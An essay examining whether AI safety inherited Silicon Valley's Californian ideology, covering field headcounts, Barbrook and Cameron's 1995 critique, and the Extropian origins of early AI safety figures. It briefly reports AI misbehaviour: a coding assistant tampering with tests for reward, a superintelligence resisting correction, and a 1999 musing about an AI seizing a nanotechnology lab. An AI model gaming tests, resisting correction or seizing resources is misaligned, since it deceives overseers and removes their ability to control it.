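# Silicon Valley techno-utopianism, the Californian ideology and AI safety

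## AI safety, the Bay Area and the charge of inherited assumptions

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm, above all catastrophe, from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it developed in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the companies that build some of the most capable AI systems. Critics argue that AI safety adopted Silicon Valley's habits of thought along with its money and staff. Those habits are best known as the "Californian ideology", a term that Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, coined in 1995 for a blend of counterculture, free-market politics and technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

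### What the field is about

OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind in London, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train these systems on examples and rewards, and a system can learn to collect the reward without learning the goal. For example, a coding assistant rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but safety researchers fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and that nobody would get a second chance to fix it. They class this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent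 loss of humanity's prospects.

Much of the work in AI safety is not alignment research, though people outside the field often use the two terms interchangeably. *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* (Nguyen and peterbarnett, 2026) lists some of the other work: measuring what models can do, assessing risks, writing policy, and "control", the design of safeguards meant to work even when a model has the wrong goals. The distinction matters to the critics' case because an assumption that supports alignment research may not support a campaign to ban superintelligence, and vice versa.

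### Who works on it, and where

The rationalists, a network centred in Berkeley around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, were discussing superintelligence long before most of the industry took notice. Effective altruism, a movement that began largely in Oxford, uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its members decided that this meant reducing existential risk. AI companies employ their own safety staff. Policy groups in Washington, London and Brussels draft proposals for governments, and a few governments have set up safety institutes. Membership of these groups overlaps a lot. A researcher at Anthropic, for example, may well read LessWrong and give to charity on effective altruist advice.

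People in the Bay Area who worry about AI do not agree on much beyond the danger. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported from an October picnic in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Dony Christie, a community organiser, held it in the hope that staff from the two companies might meet and "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, called safety an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI, strongly disagreed and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation, with companies liable for harms, and had turned down an Amazon job at nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Even at this small local gathering, there was no common view on whether engineers can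 solve the problem. Views vary even more in the wider public argument over AI, which *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) sorts into a range of factions, rejecting the picture of two opposing sides.

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the latest published headcount, puts it at about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. These figures are rough, because the author made what the post calls "an intuitive guess" for each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published output.

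The guesses are probably too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, while the table lists 30. Another noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years, and inferred from this pattern that the true technical total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate, or 900 to 1,200. That second inference is shaky, because part of the rise came from a cruder model in which each organisation has had its present number of staff since it opened.

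A fuller census may replace these numbers. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, commissioned one in the spring of 2026 and owns the data. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), written by the person who gathered the data, describes some of the difficulties. One funder held senior posts at four organisations, so a simple count would have included him four times. An incubator for young researchers spends perhaps 10 to 25 percent of its effort on AI risk and the rest on problems such as climate and global health, so it is unclear how many of its staff to count.

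No published count seems to break the AI safety field down by region, so the Bay Area's share has to be inferred. In the 2025 table, eleven of the larger technical employers are based in San Francisco, in Berkeley or at Stanford: Anthropic (40 staff), METR (31), Goodfire (29), MATS and the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 each), Constellation (18), OpenAI, FAR and Transluce (15 each), and the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research (10 each). Together they employ 223 of the 604 active technical staff, or 37 percent. Counting smaller local groups would raise that share a little, and excluding remote workers and staff in foreign offices would lower it. A reasonable guess is that between a third and two-fifths of technical staff work in the Bay Area.

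Non-technical work looks much less Californian. Its biggest employers are the European AI Office in Brussels (50 people) and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain (40). Even on the technical side, the largest entry is a British government body, the AI Security Institute in London, with 50. Headcount is a poor guide to influence, though. Unlike a policy researcher in Brussels, Anthropic and OpenAI decide how to train and release some of the most capable models in the world.

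### Techno-utopianism and cyberlibertarianism

Critics of Silicon Valley tend to conflate techno-utopianism with cyberlibertarianism. Techno-utopianism is the belief that technology will bring about a radically better society, while cyberlibertarianism is the view that digital technology frees individuals and that government should not interfere with it. Many people in the region have held both views, but neither implies the other.

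Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) is techno-utopian but not libertarian. Its hero wakes in the year 2000 to find that industrial progress has ended want, in an economy run entirely by the state. The cypherpunks of the early 1990s, programmers with a large presence in the Bay Area, are an example of cyberlibertarianism. They wanted strong encryption so that people could talk and trade without the government watching. Someone could be a cypherpunk without being a techno-utopian, for example by expecting a surveillance state and wanting tools to resist it.

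The distinction between techno-utopianism and cyberlibertarianism matters for AI safety. Someone who thinks that AGI will cure most diseases, and that nobody should build it without a government licence, is a techno-utopian but not a cyberlibertarian. So evidence that AI safety has kept one of these outlooks is not evidence that it has kept the other.

### What critics mean by "ideology"

When critics of Silicon Valley call something an ideology, they mostly mean a set of beliefs that makes a group's position seem natural or inevitable. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, a political creed. For example, surgeons may believe that only surgeons can judge an operation. The belief protects their standing, and it may also be largely correct. Calling it ideological describes what it does for surgeons and leaves open whether it is true.

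Some beliefs about technology suit the people Barbrook and Cameron called the virtual class, the well-paid engineers, designers and entrepreneurs of the digital industries. One is that technology advances under its own momentum, which would mean that nobody at an AI company chose the result or has to answer for it. Another is that only engineers understand the machines, which would mean that engineers should be in charge. The fact that these beliefs suit the virtual class is a reason to examine them closely, but it doesn't refute them.

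Maréchal (2026) makes a recent and very angry version of the charge in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. Maréchal argues that the belief in imminent AGI belongs to a Silicon Valley creed, and that some of the creed's conclusions, such as the idea that AI will transform everything and people "can only adapt", now pass for "settled fact". To describe the creed, Maréchal uses the "TESCREAL bundle", Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's acronym for seven overlapping movements, which include transhumanism (the project of using technology to go beyond human biology), rationalism and effective altruism.

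Maréchal mainly targets Elon Musk and other billionaires who want AGI as fast as possible. Many safety researchers want it slowly or never. The charge includes them mainly because of their intellectual roots in rationalism and effective altruism, which are both on the list. The central question is whether those roots are enough to support the charge.

### The inheritance argument

Critics seldom set the argument out step by step. It needs four premises:

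1. Bay Area tech culture assumes that technology brings progress, that markets drive it and that engineers should steer it.
2. AI safety's founders and institutions came out of that culture.
3. AI safety's own arguments rely on those assumptions.
4. They do so because of that origin and not on independent grounds.

If all four hold, a person who doubts Silicon Valley's outlook has little reason to trust AI safety's conclusions, however careful the reasoning built on that outlook.

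The first two premises are historical. Even if both are entirely true, very little follows from them alone, because a discipline can outgrow its founders' beliefs. Chemists took over glassware and techniques from the alchemists, but the periodic table owes nothing to the hope of turning lead into gold. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Critics can fairly reply that a belief's origins matter when nothing else supports it. If people hold a view because everyone around them does, and nobody has ever checked it, learning this should lower anyone's confidence in the view. The charge therefore depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, which suggest a test. An inherited assumption damages AI safety only if safety arguments need it and it has no support from elsewhere.

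The first half of the test rules out many local customs and beliefs as irrelevant. For example, some Bay Area technologists pay a company to freeze their bodies at death in the hope of revival. A safety researcher may be among them, but no argument for testing AI models before release depends on that practice.

In the second half, "elsewhere" has to mean grounds that a person who does not share the region's outlook could check and would have reason to accept. If it meant only outside California, a finding's credibility would depend on where the laboratory was. By this standard, the claim that AI systems can already do or assist serious harm does not count as inherited, though safety arguments need it. Marketplace reported that at the picnic Gunasekaran pointed to rogue hacking incidents and to Anthropic's reports that people had tried to use AI for cyber espionage or to build weapons. Anthropic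 has a commercial interest in its models looking powerful, so a sceptic may want confirmation from someone else. The OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, is better evidence in this respect, since the victim was another company. A person can accept either kind of evidence without believing that technology brings progress or that markets produce the best outcomes.

Other assumptions are harder to classify, such as the belief among some people in the field that someone will build AGI whatever anybody decides. The visible competition between companies is evidence for this belief, but the belief also helps to make itself true. A company that accepts it has a reason to keep developing AGI, and doing so gives its rivals the same reason. Since the evidence comes partly from outside the culture and partly from the culture's own conduct, there may be no simple yes or no answer to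 whether the assumption is inherited.

Whether the charge holds can also differ between parts of the field. A safety team inside an AI company may need to assume that its employer should be building the technology at all, while Callender, who was with the protesters outside OpenAI, plainly doesn't need that assumption.

One weakness of the test is that it misses omissions, because it examines only premises. A culture can shape a field by influencing which questions seem worth asking, even if it introduces no false beliefs into anyone's argument. Engineers might reason faultlessly about how to align a superintelligence but seldom ask who gave anyone permission to build it. Finding that kind of influence requires checking not only whether the field's arguments hold up but also whom it hires and what it counts as knowledge, as studies of its "epistemic culture" do.

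## What the 1995 essay on the Californian ideology argued

Barbrook and Cameron wrote their essay in London, partly to recruit students. In 1995 they had just founded the Hypermedia Research Centre at the University of Westminster and were setting up a master's degree on the Internet. In the introduction to a 2015 reprint, *The Internet Revolution*, Barbrook recalls Cameron handing him the latest issue of Wired, San Francisco's technology magazine. Cameron was tired of hearing people in England defend the publicly owned National Health Service but welcome free-market ideas about the Internet. The two decided to write a reply.

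Mute, a London arts and politics magazine, printed a short version of the essay on 1 September 1995. A longer version appeared that December on nettime, a mostly European mailing list, and the journal Science as Culture published a revised text in 1996. The title comes from *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels's attack on their former allies in Berlin. Barbrook told the media scholar Nathan Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that Marx and Engels meant the views they attacked could have arisen only in Germany, not that every German of the 1840s held them. Barbrook thought the same of California in the 1990s.

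### Hippies, yuppies and the virtual class

The longer version, Barbrook and Cameron's *The Californian Ideology*, begins its history on 15 May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. The police shot one man dead, and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. Reagan's side supported private enterprise and the Vietnam War, while the hippies wanted social revolution and an end to the war. Yet less than 30 years later, a single outlook in the same region combined "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies", the ambitious young professionals of the 1980s.

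Barbrook and Cameron explained the merger by the working lives of the "virtual class", a term they borrowed from Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein. Technology and media companies could automate or subcontract many jobs, but they still needed people who could invent software, chips and television programmes. Managers could not control this work as they would an assembly line, so they hired these people on fixed-term contracts. The workers were well paid and could choose much of their pace and place of work, but they had no guarantee of work after their contracts ended. An outlook that praises both personal freedom and markets would make sense to people who had some of the freedom of a hippie craftsman but depended on the market for their living.

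This plausibly explains why the ideology would appeal to contract workers, but the essay has no survey or interviews to show how many of them believed it. Barbrook told Schneider that the pair were "far too busy" with the new degree to do research in the Bay Area, and that they worked from books, magazines and whatever they could find online.

### The electronic agora and the electronic marketplace

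The essay describes two forecasts for computer networks. In one, the electronic agora (named after the public square of ancient Greek cities), everyone would be able to speak without fear of censorship. Barbrook and Cameron traced this hope to the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, whose readers on the West Coast went into community radio and home-built computers in the 1960s and 1970s. Its best-known advocate in the 1990s was Howard Rheingold, a writer on online communities, who expected activists to replace big corporations and big government with a "gift economy" in which people share information freely.

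Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler forecast an electronic marketplace, and Wired printed their views. They expected technology to break up monopolies, turn anyone with talent into an entrepreneur and shrink the power of the state.

These forecasts conflict, since people can't both replace the market with gifts and extend it to everything. Barbrook and Cameron held that the Californian ideologues avoided the conflict by accepting both without criticising either. Technological determinism made this possible, because if the network will bring freedom by itself, nobody has to decide which kind of freedom to build. The two camps were also both hostile to the state. The New Left, the radical movement of the 1960s, blamed it for funding the arms industry, and the New Right blamed it for interfering with markets.

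Barbrook and Cameron argued that, as a result, the ideology left no room for political debate. In the shorter version for Mute, they wrote that the ideologues believed political arguments over the future had "now become meaningless" (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995). Three decades later, Maréchal objects in much the same way to the idea that people "can only adapt" to AI.

Barbrook and Cameron were determinists themselves up to a point. They wrote that competition would eventually force every major industrial economy to "wire up" its population, and that only the social and cultural effects were unknown. They disagreed with people who thought technology would also determine what kind of society came with the network. This makes the essay less useful than its reputation suggests to critics who use it against the belief that AGI is inevitable.

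### Jefferson's slaves

Both camps liked to call their future a "Jeffersonian democracy", after Thomas Jefferson's ideal of a republic of self-sufficient citizens. Jefferson wanted every American to have at least 50 acres of land, so that nobody would depend on a master. But he owned nearly 200 slaves. Barbrook and Cameron thought that his independence depended on the labour of people who had none, and that the freedom of the virtual class had a similar basis.

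Barbrook and Cameron cited the low pay and unhealthy factories of the non-union workers who made Silicon Valley's chips. They also cited telephone companies that were passing over poor inner-city districts when they built new services, and well-paid professionals who were moving to guarded suburbs. They forecast a new "apartheid" between the information-rich and the information-poor. According to Barbrook, the passages on Jefferson annoyed Rheingold and Louis Rossetto, the editor of Wired, more than anything else in the essay.

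The comparison with Jefferson shows that a society can praise liberty while denying it to most of the people who make that liberty possible. But his conduct is not evidence about programmers in 1995, so the case against the virtual class has to rest on factory wages and access to telephone service. Even if every charge about these is true, low wages and poor service are far less severe than slavery.

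Barbrook and Cameron claimed that rich white Californians, frightened after the Los Angeles riots of 1992, wanted mechanical servants who would never rebel, and that the search for artificial intelligence (AI) "reveals this desire". In the same part of the essay, they mentioned the Extropians, a Californian group who hoped to become living machines. Gary Kamiya, reviewing the argument for the online magazine Salon in 1997, accepted its main points but called the claim about racism ludicrous. He was right about the AI passage at least. Its support is a reference to Isaac Asimov's robot novels, and much of the early AI research took place in Massachusetts, Pittsburgh and Edinburgh, where fear of a Californian underclass does not explain it.

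### Public money, hobbyists and Minitel

The essay's historical argument is more solid. Wired's writers credited free enterprise with creating the digital world, and Barbrook and Cameron replied that it came from a mixed economy of state, business and amateurs. The American defence budget had subsidised computing since the Korean War, when IBM built a programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one. For its first twenty years, the Internet depended almost entirely on federal money, which came through the military and the universities.

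Hobbyists also developed much of the technology. Amateurs who wanted cheap machines of their own invented the personal computer, and students who wanted to play fantasy games wrote one of the first programs for talking over a network in real time. Public spending paid for California's irrigation, highways and universities, and the state's high-tech firms had sold the government planes, missiles and electronics for decades. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the microchip market, Silicon Valley's libertarians joined a state-sponsored cartel without apparent discomfort.

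Some of the essay's details are unreliable. It presents Charles Babbage's Difference Engine as the first computer and a product of government money. The Mute version puts the grant at £517,470; the longer version puts it at £17,470, which is about right. Babbage never finished the machine, so it is weak evidence that government funding produced the first computer.

The Internet certainly began as a federal project, but that proves less than Barbrook and Cameron wanted it to. A libertarian can accept that the Pentagon paid for the early network and still think private companies are better at bringing it to the public. Answering that objection requires an example of a state putting ordinary people online, and Barbrook and Cameron had one in France's Minitel.

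Minitel was a French network of simple text terminals. The nationalised telephone company launched it in 1981 and gave a free terminal to anyone willing to do without a paper directory. People usually don't want to join a new network until enough others have, and the free terminals solved that problem. Once there were users, businesses and community groups had a reason to offer services, and millions of French people were soon booking tickets, flirting and organising politically online. Barbrook used Minitel to book a high-speed train seat in Paris in 1984, when only computer enthusiasts went online in London.

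A state monopoly can create a mass online public, as France's did with Minitel years before the market did so anywhere. But it may not be able to keep up afterwards. The essay already called Minitel's technology dated, and the service closed in 2012, long after the Internet had overtaken it. Barbrook later told Schneider that a Europe-wide Minitel might have put the continent on a different path, but that getting the national telephone monopolies to work together would have been "really difficult".

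### What the authors wanted instead

Barbrook and Cameron called for a European programme involving the state, companies and do-it-yourself culture. Governments would ensure that every citizen could connect to a fibre-optic network at the lowest possible price. Building it would create jobs during mass unemployment, and universal access would prevent a split between information-rich and information-poor. They hoped Europe's technical workers would see themselves as "artist-engineers" who design the next stage of modern life, and they wanted to keep some of California's entrepreneurial energy.

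Barbrook and Cameron also had high hopes for technology. They called the long-term gains from the network "immeasurable" and wrote of its "Promethean possibilities". In the terms used earlier, they opposed cyberlibertarianism but were fairly close to techno-utopianism. They gave skilled technical workers a leading part in shaping the future, provided the public joined them. The essay is therefore good support for the claim that Silicon Valley trusted markets too much, but weaker support for the claim that it was wrong to expect great things from technology or to give engineers a large say.

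### The replies

Mute printed several replies in 1996, and *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) counts seven altogether. The angriest came from Rossetto, who called the essay an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk" and accused its authors of not understanding how technology spreads. Rossetto argued that new devices start out expensive, and that wealthy early buyers pay for the improvements that later make them cheap enough for everyone. In Rossetto's view, European taxes had held technology back by leaving people less to spend on it, and governments had then wasted the revenue on giant projects with firms such as Siemens and Philips.

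Rossetto had a point about prices. Barbrook writes in his own 2015 introduction that falling prices of PCs and modems brought the English public online, despite a telephone company that showed no interest in them. But this explains how technology spreads, and doesn't address the evidence about who paid to invent it. Minitel also counts against Rossetto's claim that almost all of Europe's state-backed projects had been disasters.

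Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that "technological utopianism was hardly a defining characteristic" of it. The essay partly supports him, since it mentions hippies who rejected scientific progress as a false god and wanted to return to nature. Barbrook and Cameron's argument requires only that a technophile minority influenced the computer industry, though they often wrote as if they meant hippies in general. Kaplan also saw in them the same technological naivety and elitism that they saw in McLuhan's hippie followers. Their hopes for artist-engineers make that criticism hard to dismiss.

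David Hudson, of the online journal Rewired, agreed with most of the essay but thought it mistook the views of one magazine, Wired, for those of a whole industry. He saw many ideologies among people in technology. This is the most damaging objection, because the authors' only evidence from the Bay Area was what they had read. It also fits Barbrook's later statement that they aimed to expose inconsistencies in Wired's politics.

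Some evidence suggests that the ideology was real. The essay criticized Kevin Kelly, the magazine's executive editor, for equating market competition with Darwinian evolution. In a later post, *The California Ideology*, Kelly recalled that he first thought the ideology "imaginary" and then became "more sympathetic to its reality". His change of mind makes it harder to argue that two Londoners invented the ideology, though it doesn't show what thousands of engineers believed.

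Celia Pearce, a game designer who counted herself a member of the virtual class, accepted the essay's diagnosis but disliked its portrait of people like her. The people she knew took "tremendous personal risk", taught one another what they had just learned and ran small firms that had to cooperate to survive. Her account corrects the essay's picture of yuppies behind armed guards, but it is compatible with the essay's explanation, which relies on contract workers having no security. People who have put their savings into a start-up have a strong motive to believe that markets reward people who take risks.

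From the European left, Franco Berardi attacked the talk of a "European way" of state intervention. Berardi argued that Europe had to look for some other approach because it was behind in technology. Europe's record since then mostly supports Berardi. Hepp and colleagues credit the European Union with privacy rules that changed how companies behave worldwide, and European governments with useful investment in open-source software, but conclude that neither produced a decisive counterweight to Silicon Valley. Cooperatives owned by their workers or users have stayed small beside companies with venture capital. China built a rival industry by blocking American platforms and disciplining its own tech giants. Its example shows that a determined state can redirect the Internet economy, but Barbrook and Cameron did not have such authoritarian methods in mind.

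### Later scholarship

Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) is the most important revision of the essay's history. Turner, a media historian at Stanford, traced the history of the people around Stewart Brand, who in 1968 began publishing the Whole Earth Catalog, a guide to tools and books for people who wanted to educate themselves and shape their surroundings. This Whole Earth network had close ties to the Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists developed ideas for the personal computer, and to the WELL (an early online community), and later to Wired.

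Turner's history confirms that the counterculture and the computer industry were connected, but through different people than Barbrook and Cameron described. They wrote about defeated radicals who drifted to the right. Turner found that Wired's editors came out of the New Communalists, the part of the counterculture that founded communes and hoped to change society through new tools and ways of thinking, without party politics or protest. Barbrook conceded the point to Schneider, saying that this group was "never on the left" and that the Whole Earth Catalog was completely silent on the Vietnam War.

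People who had already given up on politics in 1968 could like free markets in 1995 without betraying their earlier beliefs, so the fusion of hippies and yuppies that the essay set out to explain is less contradictory than it looked.

Turner agreed with part of the class argument. In *Cyberspace as the New Frontier*, Turner wrote that a particular community of manufacturers, programmers, consultants and academics had deliberately created and promoted the image of cyberspace as a new frontier, partly for their own social and economic advantage. Other scholars put less weight on California. Turner quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1997 that with every new technology "the basic conceit is always the same": it will bring wealth, freedom, community and personal fulfilment. If telephones and aeroplanes raised the same hopes, hippies and contract work are not needed to explain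 the hopes of the 1990s. Winner did think those hopes had since been combined with radical individualism and free-market economics, and he called the combination "cyberlibertarian".

David Golumbia took up that word in *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), published posthumously. The book mainly argues that people on the left also repeat the idea that governments should leave the Internet alone, and that repeating it helps corporations and the far right whatever the speaker's politics. This explains the English Wired readers who so annoyed Cameron. But the category risks becoming too wide. Someone who opposes mass surveillance by the police may share nothing with Gingrich except a wish to limit one use of state power.

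*Homesteading on a Superhighway* (Schneider, 2023) extends the argument from economics to the design of software. Most social media gives whoever starts a group nearly total control over it, with no elections, boards or term limits, so members who dislike the result can leave but can't vote. Schneider calls this "implicit feudalism" and compares it to the American homestead, where the male owner ruled his household but counted as a democratic citizen in town. This is an original extension of the essay's passages on Jefferson, and the observation about software is easy to check. Schneider also claims that such habits helped bring authoritarian movements to power, which is much harder to establish because those movements have many other causes.

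Alice Marwick's fieldwork among social media start-ups in the 2000s supplied some of the direct observation that the essay lacked. Marwick found a strong faith in entrepreneurs and an idealised view of the Internet, but warned against treating them as local to the Bay Area, because people all over the world now talk this way. Barbrook has come to a similar view, saying that in hindsight "it was the American ideology". When Schneider asked what the essay got wrong, Barbrook could think of nothing, but said that it had left implicit how the collapse of the Soviet Union removed any visible alternative to capitalism.

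Hepp and colleagues, introducing a journal issue on the essay's influence, judge the essay overstated in places and "a polemic as much as an analysis", which seems fair. The essay's account of public funding holds up, as does the broad link it draws between the counterculture and the computer industry. Its claims about what most people in the industry believed, and why, remain largely untested.

### Schneider's case that the ideology has returned

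During Donald Trump's first term, the ideology seemed to be in retreat. Tech workers staged walkouts, formed unions and forced their employers to give up contracts for surveillance and immigration enforcement. *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025) argues that this period is over. Technology chiefs stood behind Trump at the 2025 inauguration, companies dismissed the teams that policed their platforms, and competition with China became a reason to welcome military contracts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen adopted the label, calling the ideology "real and correct".

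Schneider complains more broadly that technology has replaced political decisions. Cities get ride-hailing apps where they might have built public transport, and cryptocurrencies spread where governments might have regulated banks. On AI, Schneider thinks Washington is waiting to see where technology and the market lead.

There is strong evidence of a swing back towards business, but it is less clear that the ideology Barbrook and Cameron described has returned. The ideologues of 1995 expected the state to wither away, whereas the executives at the inauguration were seeking its favour. Schneider could answer that Silicon Valley always relied on defence money while criticising government, as the essay documented, and that only the rhetoric has changed. But hostility to the state was one of the two beliefs that held the original ideology together, so a version without it needs a new explanation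 of what unites its followers.

AI is an uncertain fit for the Californian ideology. Barbrook told Schneider in 2023 that AI was a new area in which the ideology "reproduces itself again", with the old mixture of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs. In the same interview, he said driverless cars were about as far from it as one can get, because only a big corporation can supply the computing power they need. The most capable AI models also need enormous computing power. Schneider suggested that passing off a big corporate project as something else was central to the ideology, and Barbrook allowed that this was "the next step".

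The tone has also changed. Schneider describes AI companies as announcing a disruption that could end in "paradise or cataclysm". Neither Rheingold nor Gingrich forecast a cataclysm, although they disagreed about almost everything else.

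## From the Extropian mailing list to the first AI safety organisations

Barbrook and Cameron attacked the "Extropian cult" twice in their essay. They mocked European artists and academics for imitating its "post-human" philosophers. They also treated its members' hope of becoming living machines as a daydream of the virtual class, who imagined their privileges would one day include immortality.

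Three years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were arguing on the Extropians' mailing list about whether a superintelligence would be kind to people. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, and Bostrom later founded an institute at Oxford. Both did a great deal to create AI safety, so the list is the best evidence for the second premise of the inheritance argument, that the field's founders and institutions came out of Bay Area tech culture.

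### What the Extropians believed

Max More, an English-born philosopher, ran the Extropy Institute from Marina del Rey, on the Los Angeles coast, some 300 miles from Silicon Valley. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, vitality, opportunity, growth and several other desirable things, and set out five principles for increasing it.

"Boundless expansion" meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and eventually spreading into space. "Self-transformation" meant improving oneself through reason and experiment. The methods would at first include meditation and brain-enhancing drugs, and later "uploading", which would move a personality out of its biological body. "Dynamic optimism" meant expecting success and working for it, and "intelligent technology" meant using science to overcome natural limits. The fifth principle, "spontaneous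 order", meant preferring arrangements that nobody plans, above all free markets.

The Observer (1995) reported that the Extropians' influences included the libertarian writers Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek, as well as comic books and cryonics, and that members had their own handshake. Max More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that privatising the air might help with pollution.

The Extropians were more extreme than most of the people Barbrook and Cameron wrote about. Gingrich's supporters and Rheingold both promised a Jeffersonian democracy, whereas More listed democracy, along with tribalism and feudalism, as something humanity was evolving away from. But More also had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts". So the Extropians shared the faith in progress and markets attributed to Bay Area tech culture in the inheritance argument, but officially rejected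 the idea that engineers should be in charge.

Extropianism was also an unlikely source for a field that predicts catastrophe. Max More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he accused environmentalists of hallucinating disaster and promised to resist any state that tried to judge whether people's experiments on themselves were safe. The politics later softened. More told the list in 1996 that "self-ownership" would replace the principle of spontaneous order, and version 3.1 of the principles, which the Christian Transhumanism Wiki reproduces, has "open society" instead.

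The mailing list also had contributors outside California. In 1998 they and their Californian counterparts included Robin Hanson, an economist; Hal Finney, a cypherpunk programmer; Bostrom, a doctoral student in London; and Yudkowsky, a self-taught 19-year-old from Chicago.

### The argument of December 1998

People on the list usually used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, after which nobody could predict events. Yudkowsky wanted it as soon as possible. Bostrom was less sure, and Yudkowsky (1998) answered him point by point.

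Bostrom granted that a very intelligent being should be able to tell good from bad, but saw no reason it would have to act on that knowledge, since clever people can be wicked. He wanted programmers to build strong moral drives into a superintelligence, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that any set of values people wrote down would contain mistakes, and that an AI rewriting itself might amplify them. For example, an AI ordered to protect humans, but given too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to change and ignore their screams. He thought it safer to build an AI that would work out the correct morality for itself. He even thought it would be immoral to ensure that a superintelligence was kind to humans, because this would impose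 human guesses on a better judge.

He also rejected delaying the Singularity, which he compared to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people "could manage to get run over trying to slow it down". This is technological determinism in almost its purest form.

Bostrom claimed that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and Yudkowsky, on the other side of the same exchange, claimed that written-down values go wrong. These claims later became two of the main arguments for alignment research, and neither relies on markets, progress or the wisdom of engineers.

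### Why Yudkowsky was in a hurry

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his early faith in technology to his father and to science fiction. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to forecasts of famine and exhausted resources. He came to see history as a struggle between the scientists who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and anaesthetics. People who said technology had risks as well as benefits sounded to him as if they wanted to regulate it out of existence.

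This resembles the Californian ideology, but he picked it up without living in the Bay Area. Barbrook and Cameron also compared the free-market future to science fiction novels by Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, full of space traders and lone geniuses. Yudkowsky and the readers of Wired may have grown up with some of the same books.

His first argument for haste was philosophical, and he reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. The expected value of an action is therefore p × V, where p is the probability that life has a meaning and V is the action's value if it does. Since p is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action is best, so people should act as though life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to discover that meaning in 2,500 years, so it made sense to build a superintelligence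 that could.

In 1997 he thought this also dealt with the fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone. He reasoned that there could be no objection if killing everyone was right, or if nothing was right or wrong. He missed a third possibility, that the machine might kill everyone even though doing so was wrong, because he assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it.

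The second argument for haste was about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom. In 1997 or 1998, other technology enthusiasts said that defence against such machines would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. Yudkowsky replied that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon. During this dispute, he first noticed that humanity might die out. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to keep his old plan.

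In March 1999, Yudkowsky told the list that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance of survival. Another member, den Otter (1999), quoted him as giving 2020 as the most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI and predicting a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. By those dates, the weapons would arrive before the AI. den Otter concluded that they needed a spaceship, while Yudkowsky concluded that he couldn't be "picky about what kind of Singularity" he accepted. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, an otherwise satirical post, reprints Yudkowsky's passage in full.

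That post also quotes Bostrom saying in 2002 that it would be desirable to get superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks. Fear of extinction did not in itself make either of them favour delay, because someone who expects a worse danger to arrive before superintelligence, and trusts AI to deal with it, has a reason to build it sooner.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described how a small group could bring about the Singularity by writing the core of an AI as open-source software and promoting the idea to businesses as a cheaper way to produce programs. Companies and volunteers would do most of the remaining work. The target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would be the project's main funders. He wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI or, if that failed, evade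 the rules, and that the project might have to move to Australia or China.

Other messages from that year have a similar tone. In March, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that his cause was about making money, because it had less money than time or brains. In August, he imagined an AI taking over a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, so that everything would be finished "before anyone has time to panic". In that message's signature, he said he voted for Libertarians.

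These documents are probably the best historical evidence the critics have. They combine technological determinism, hostility to regulation and an appeal for Silicon Valley money, and they leave nearly everyone on Earth out of the decision. But they are plans for building a superintelligence quickly, written by a man who at the time thought precautions would only make things worse. They count against AI safety only if their assumptions survived into the later arguments for caution.

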